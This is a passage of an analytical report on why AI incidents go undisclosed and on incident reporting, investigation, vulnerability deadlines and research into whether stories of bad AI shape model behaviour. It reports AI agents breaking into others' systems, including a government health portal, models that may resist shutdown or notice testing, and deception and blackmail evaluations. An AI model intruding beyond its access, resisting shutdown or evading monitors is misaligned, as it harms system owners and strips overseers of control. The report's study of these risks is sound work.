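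*Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, summarises a remedy proposed in the parliamentary inquiry's final report. Companies would have to report incidents by a deadline. Regulators could not use information in these reports to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The American year 2000 law made a similar distinction. However, the proposed protection, as Piper Alderman describes it, restrains regulators but not private litigants, and the scheduler's supplier would probably fear lawsuits from 40 hospitals more than a fine.

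It is hard to tell how much the fear of lawsuits contributed to OpenAI's delay. Kwon gave other reasons, and few companies would admit to this one in public.

### Commercial reputation

Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring "public backlash" and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, each company has a reason to want its rivals to keep quiet too. OpenAI and Anthropic both had projects at stake in Australia, where they were waiting for clearance of large data centres. An August survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) found that 44% of Australians already saw AI as a risk, while 17% saw it as an opportunity.

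The usual remedy is mandatory reporting, because when reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses problems attracts bad publicity and looks less safe than one that says nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would accept such a rule, and Kwon said society's representatives should be making more of these decisions.

Governments can easily support a reporting rule before its details are settled. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the Medicare case and promised compulsory reporting. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was only to "consider" this. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the announcement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define what counts as an out-of-control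 model.

Waiting did not protect OpenAI's reputation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese came to describe the hack as minor, but his government still called the company's disclosure "inadequate".

### Contracts that keep staff quiet

Employees often know about a failure before anyone outside does. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. The next month 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI break no law. The later Medicare breach supports their argument, if the Australian reporting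 that it was legal is correct.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons heard similar complaints in 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees described contractual restrictions and financial penalties that discourage people from raising concerns. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of a duty to report near misses.

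California's Senate Bill 53 is a partial remedy. It protects employees of the largest AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only if managing such dangers is part of their job. It also requires those developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law would not help an engineer at the scheduler's supplier, which is probably too small to be covered. A law for safety-critical systems would have to protect anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith, and void contract terms that forbid such reports.

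Some staff do discuss the risks publicly. The State of AI, a newsletter, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed in September with a colleague who had resigned over the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. But a general warning like his reveals no customer's secrets. Confidentiality terms matter most to an engineer who wants to disclose the details of a specific failure, such as the hospital and the date.

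### Classification

Governments can forbid disclosure. On 18 September, a briefing for the Australian minister responsible for the Medicare portal called the breach "classified" and "low impact". The same day, the security chief of Services Australia told her office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

A short silence was reasonable because staff were still checking how far the agent had gone, and other government sites might have had the same weakness. But the portal had been offline for three days, so announcing the intrusion would not have helped anyone else get in. Officials can usually publish the fact of a failure, its date and its consequences well before they can safely publish the method. Hart and Goldwater did something similar with the false missile warnings of 1980.

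According to Bot Mutiny, which relies on the Guardian, the government released the official review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so the public could read the remedies without knowing what had gone wrong. The emails and texts came out on 23 November only because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for them. The inquiry wants a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, which could make such requests routinely.

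### Political cost

The documents also show officials considering how they would look. One of the minister's staff saw news that OpenAI was about to disclose incidents in other countries and asked whether it would publish the Australian one too. Another suggested telling Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". In that case, fear of awkward questions led officials to tell more people. Politicians have less reason to hide a failure if they expect to be asked later when they knew about it.

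Companies face political risks too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic expects its views on safety could bring it extra scrutiny or unfair treatment by regulators. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic also sees a risk in not taking a position.

A fixed timetable would make disclosure less damaging for everyone. If a health authority had to publish every suspected corruption of an AI system within, say, five days, the notice would be routine, and critics could not accuse a minister of choosing a bad moment or burying the news.

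### One company at a time

Irregular is a security company that tests models for several AI developers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions that by August OpenAI had added to its account that incidents involving Irregular and the British government's AI Security Institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, whose agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no breach of that country's government sites.

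Each developer thus checks its own records and publishes its own account on a date it chooses. Outsiders have to compare these accounts to see whether one contractor's arrangements went wrong with several companies' models, which would be a common-cause failure. The contractor is in the best position to spot such a failure, but its clients decide what to announce. A reporting law could fix this fairly easily by requiring reports from whoever runs the test as well as from the company that owns the model.

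Dubach defends OpenAI's habit of revising its public account, as long as each correction is dated. He is right, because a company that could never correct its account would have another excuse to delay publishing it.

### What investors are told

Most of these motives favor secrecy, but securities law encourages disclosure. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important.

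Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, nearly five months after announcing that it had submitted a confidential draft (Anthropic, 2026). Of the 335 pages, 93 are about risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic also conceded in the draft that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

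Whether a company presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility matters more than the number of pages, since lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect the company. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission complaint that it had described the misuse of its users' data this way. Anthropic did better by citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

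Still, a prospectus protects investors. A hospital manager can learn from it that models may cause harm, but not which services would stop or whom to call. The draft didn't give a figure for safety spending either, though Anthropic had said in September that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one sample week.

### Investigating an AI failure like a plane crash

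Airlines have the same reasons for secrecy as AI companies, but the public usually learns why an aircraft crashed. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites a former OpenAI safety employee who thinks AI companies lack the safety culture that aviation acquired through experience. Part of that culture depends on law. In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation.

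The METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack is the closest AI has come to an NTSB investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

| | Hugging Face review | US air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI invited the reviewers | The law requires it |
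| Who sets the scope | OpenAI, which chose 7–13 July | The NTSB |
| Access | Six days on OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 agent transcripts and talks with staff | Wreckage, flight recorders, and any records and witnesses the NTSB summons |
| Who can cut the report | OpenAI, though the authors say they noted any cut that affected their conclusions | The NTSB decides what to publish |

The week OpenAI chose covers the attack but not the preceding weeks, when OpenAI missed warning signs and made its own mistakes. The reviewers thanked OpenAI and called its cooperation an excellent precedent. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken the credit for independence, and wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary. Both reactions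 are fair. Even narrow access was worth having, because three people in six days found something that the press had got wrong, but no company should choose which week of its own accident an investigator may examine.

METR has since asked for much more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, recreate the situation, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, it would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Companies will resist opening their training data to outsiders, and METR suggests a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

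Aviation also has the advantage, which no law can copy, that everybody knows when an airliner has crashed. Nobody can investigate a corrupted AI system until someone reports it. The Australian inquiry proposed placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). Such experts might have shortened the 29 days when OpenAI knew but said nothing. They would have helped less during the 54 days before that, when the company didn't know either.

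### Do companies warn of danger when it suits them?

Some people think AI companies talk about danger too much because it makes their products sound powerful. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, from November 2025, reports that some in Silicon Valley accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating the risks to help his company's reputation and business. The State of AI says that for years Anthropic had little to lose by talking about extinction, and that doing so set it apart from its competitors.

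Amodei replied that his concerns were genuine. He said that people could already verify some of his claims, while others depended on the future, and "we're not always gonna be right".

The prospectus is a partial test of whether Anthropic's warnings are only advertising, because its directors had to sign it and can be held liable for it in court. They kept the warning about existential risk, which they would have had good reason to drop if it were only advertising. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger very seriously, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played it down by mentioning extinction briefly and treating most problems with its models as ordinary ones. Critics have accused Anthropic of both exaggerating the danger to the public and minimising it to investors. Both could be true if Anthropic adjusts its tone to its audience, though a lawyer's caution would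 produce much the same text.

Motives can't settle whether a warning is true, since a company may profit from a true warning and a sincere employee may be wrong. It is more useful to ask how much a disclosure could harm the company that makes it. A company risks little by saying that AI in general might end humanity, and may even impress customers. It risks much more by saying "our agent entered your health portal in June, and we have known since August", which OpenAI put off saying for a month. The scheduler's supplier might be willing to sponsor a conference on the distant dangers of AI in the same week that it was deciding whether to tell the hospitals about Friday's update.

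## Can describing a failure help to bring it about?

Even someone with no lawsuit or embarrassment to fear could argue for secrecy, because a published account of how the hospital scheduler fails might teach an attacker to corrupt it. The account might also end up in the text that developers use to train later models, and some researchers think stories about misbehaving AI make those models more likely to misbehave.

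### Dangerous facts and dangerous ideas

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) warned that people easily overlook the risks of spreading true information, which are often subtler than physical threats. *Types of information hazards*, a forum summary of his categories, distinguishes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from a general idea that is risky even without details. Drawing attention to something already known can also be a hazard.

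Publishing instructions for tampering with the scheduler's update would be dangerous, but mentioning that someone could tamper with it is much less so, since any capable attacker has already thought of it. A newspaper's list of hospitals without paper fallbacks could attract attackers even if each hospital had already disclosed this on its own website.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let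 someone repeat the experiments.

Scientists who wanted full publication replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in birds. The journals were willing to leave out the details if researchers with a good reason could still get them, but no government had a system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The following month the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

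The board's first proposal was reasonable, but it failed largely because the people who needed the method had no other way to get it. This problem would be easier to solve for the scheduler, because its supplier has a list of customers. The proposal also came too late to keep the idea secret, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011.

### A deadline for software flaws

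Software engineers have a routine for the same problem. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers responsible for the program, who get a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before the finder publishes the details. The delay protects users, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report. In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, decided that if a company met the deadline, it would wait another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install the fix (Willis, 2021).

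Publication seems to speed up repairs. Ashish Arora and colleagues reported in 2010 that once a flaw became public, the company's chance of releasing a repair at any given moment rose almost two and a half times. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from Arora's group covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws went unrepaired for longer than private ones, perhaps because finders tend to report the most serious flaws privately and companies fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that private reporting delayed repairs by 35% on average, but by only about 13% for severe flaws.

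These percentages are unreliable. By the post's own account, its model fits the data poorly. The printed results also show a positive coefficient for private reporting, which in this kind of model normally means faster repair, so either a label or the conclusion is reversed. Arora's estimate is a better guide, although it describes the software industry of two decades ago.

Publishing a working attack, rather than only describing a failure, may help attackers. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 flaws that attackers had used. The study found that when attack code became public before a fix existed, criminals got a head start and companies didn't respond with more urgency. Kenna Security, one of the two organisations behind the study, sold products for managing such flaws, but the finding is plausible because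 companies can't install a fix that doesn't exist.

### Has AI shortened the safe delay?

A delay is safe only until someone else finds the flaw. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4%. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be about 16% within 90 days and 5.5% within 30. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used for many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended.

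Two of the most active finders of software flaws have shortened their disclosure deadlines. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days and will publish on the deadline whether or not a repair exists. Its deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines, from 1 January 2027, of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic will generally still hold back the full technical details for 30 days after a repair. Project Zero thinks such a wait is pointless because attackers can work out the flaw from the repair.

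Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US standards institute NIST, compared public records from before and after capable AI tools arrived. The records do not yet show attackers moving faster. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

| Measure | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published from January to October | 39,638 (in 2025) | 89,749 |
| Median time from report to repair, in one large disclosure programme | 96 to 119 days | In the same range |
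| Median time from publication to official listing as attacked | 2 to 5 days | In the same range |
| Median time from publication to public attack code | 1 to 2 days | 5 days |

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from the Zero Day Clock project and reports very different figures. The median time from publication to the first exploit fell from 771 days for flaws published in 2018 to zero for those published in 2025 and 2026. Lbath and colleagues' figure of 2 to 5 days covers only flaws that reached the official list within 90 days, so it leaves out the slow cases that kept the 2018 median high. The Zero Day Clock exaggerates the recent speed, because exploits that take two years to appear can't yet be counted for flaws published in 2026. *Certifying Ghosts* warns that the data do not prove AI caused the fall. Another series that Lbath and colleagues cite had already dropped from 63 days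 to 5 by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

The new deadlines therefore respond mostly to demonstrations, in which AI models have turned a public repair into a working attack within hours. Preparing before criminals do this widely is sensible, but repairs are slow. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629, or 12%. The companies that Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers would "burn out and give up".

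A 30-day disclosure deadline may be long enough for a company that updates its own product automatically. Google's Chrome browser team already repairs flaws found by AI in a median of 16 to 26 days. The deadline is too short for equipment that a hospital has to test before changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

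### Consequences without methods

Planners can avoid most of this difficulty, because an emergency plan rarely needs the method of attack. Google's Project Zero similarly leaves out the method when it gives early notice of software flaws, under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the affected company and product and says when the disclosure deadline expires. TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* quotes Willis's assurance that the notice contains no technical details or attack code. Other companies that use the product then know a repair is coming and can prepare to install it.

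The hospitals could divide their account of the Friday night update like this:

| Part of the account | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Which patients could wait too long, and what harm that could do | Everyone |
| Whom patients should call, and how hospitals will work on paper | Everyone |
| The exact number of delays that makes staff switch the scheduler off | Hospitals, the supplier and inspectors |
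| How someone could alter an update, and any weakness not yet repaired | The supplier and the people who repair or check the system |

The exact limit belongs in the third row because an attacker who knew that 50 delayed patients would trigger a shutdown could stop at 49. The public can still know that a limit exists and who enforces it.

Publishing the consequences of a failure can do harm. The chemical scenarios that Congress restricted in 1999 contained no instructions for an attack, but they showed where one would kill the most people. A hospital authority should therefore describe what would happen at a typical hospital rather than rank its hospitals by the number of patients at risk. Naming a faulty product may also help attackers more than it used to, because they can now have an AI agent search it for the flaw.

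### Can stories about bad AI make AI bad?

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then teach it to behave as an assistant in post-training. The pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive people. A model might learn from these works how an AI is supposed to act, a risk researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' or users' intentions.

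Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most material about AI, more than 9% of the pretraining documents. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including news stories, research papers and film plots. The third model's documents described AI systems choosing a harmful action, while the fourth's described them considering one but choosing a better action.

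The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources and described situations that the invented documents covered. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

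| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The third row is the most relevant to people who write failure scenarios, and it is fairly reassuring. Tice and colleagues generated roughly seven million documents about bad AI. Adding them to the training data raised the share of bad choices by six percentage points in the situations they described and not at all in others. A hospital's published plan would be one more document among billions. The second row is more worrying, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable material about AI, so the result can't show that the failure stories were the cause. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect a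 small model that couldn't tell the two actions apart.

Some of these differences survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already been trained on examples of it. They trained each model only once, and a multiple-choice answer doesn't show what a model would do with control of a real system.

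OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good stories, another on as many of the bad ones, and a third on neither, then taught all three to reason through problems. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On tests closer to ordinary use, including whether the model would deceive a user or blackmail someone, the copies trained on good and bad stories mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average.

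These results seriously challenge the idea that stories about bad AI do lasting damage, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It added the stories after pretraining and used far fewer than a model would see during pretraining, so exposure during pretraining might still have an effect that the experiments did not show.

Before Tice and colleagues published, the AI Futures Project had dismissed the worry in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about losing control of AI. It argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it learned to be and not like the Terminator. However, a model that is polite in conversation can still have a harmful tendency that appears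 only under pressure. OpenAI's results nevertheless support the group's view of post-training.

### Filtering, better stories or silence

Developers could filter failure stories out of their training text while the stories stay on the web for people to read. Writers could help by adding an agreed marker to a page, as the makers of some AI tests do, so that developers can find and exclude it. This works only if every developer respects the marker. Filtering out everything about AI would also remove information a model might later need to help staff recognise failures.

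Filtering makes more sense for narrow technical material. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which might help a model detect when it is being monitored. Planners can apply the rule they would use for human attackers and describe the consequences of a failure publicly without including such methods.

In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding stories of AI behaving well worked better than filtering, and it lowered the models' average scores on ordinary abilities by at most four percentage points. OpenAI's results suggest that the benefit may not last in a more capable model, so developers shouldn't rely on it. Still, adding these stories lets developers try to correct a possible harm without asking anyone else to stop writing about AI failures.

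Withholding failure plans is the weakest remedy for the training problem, because the novels and films are already in the training data. A hospital authority that withheld its plan would change that data very little, but its patients would lose the page that tells them whom to call. The Friday night update is also unlikely to teach a model bad habits, because the scheduler in the story follows a bad update, without scheming against anyone, until a member of staff notices the delays and switches it off.
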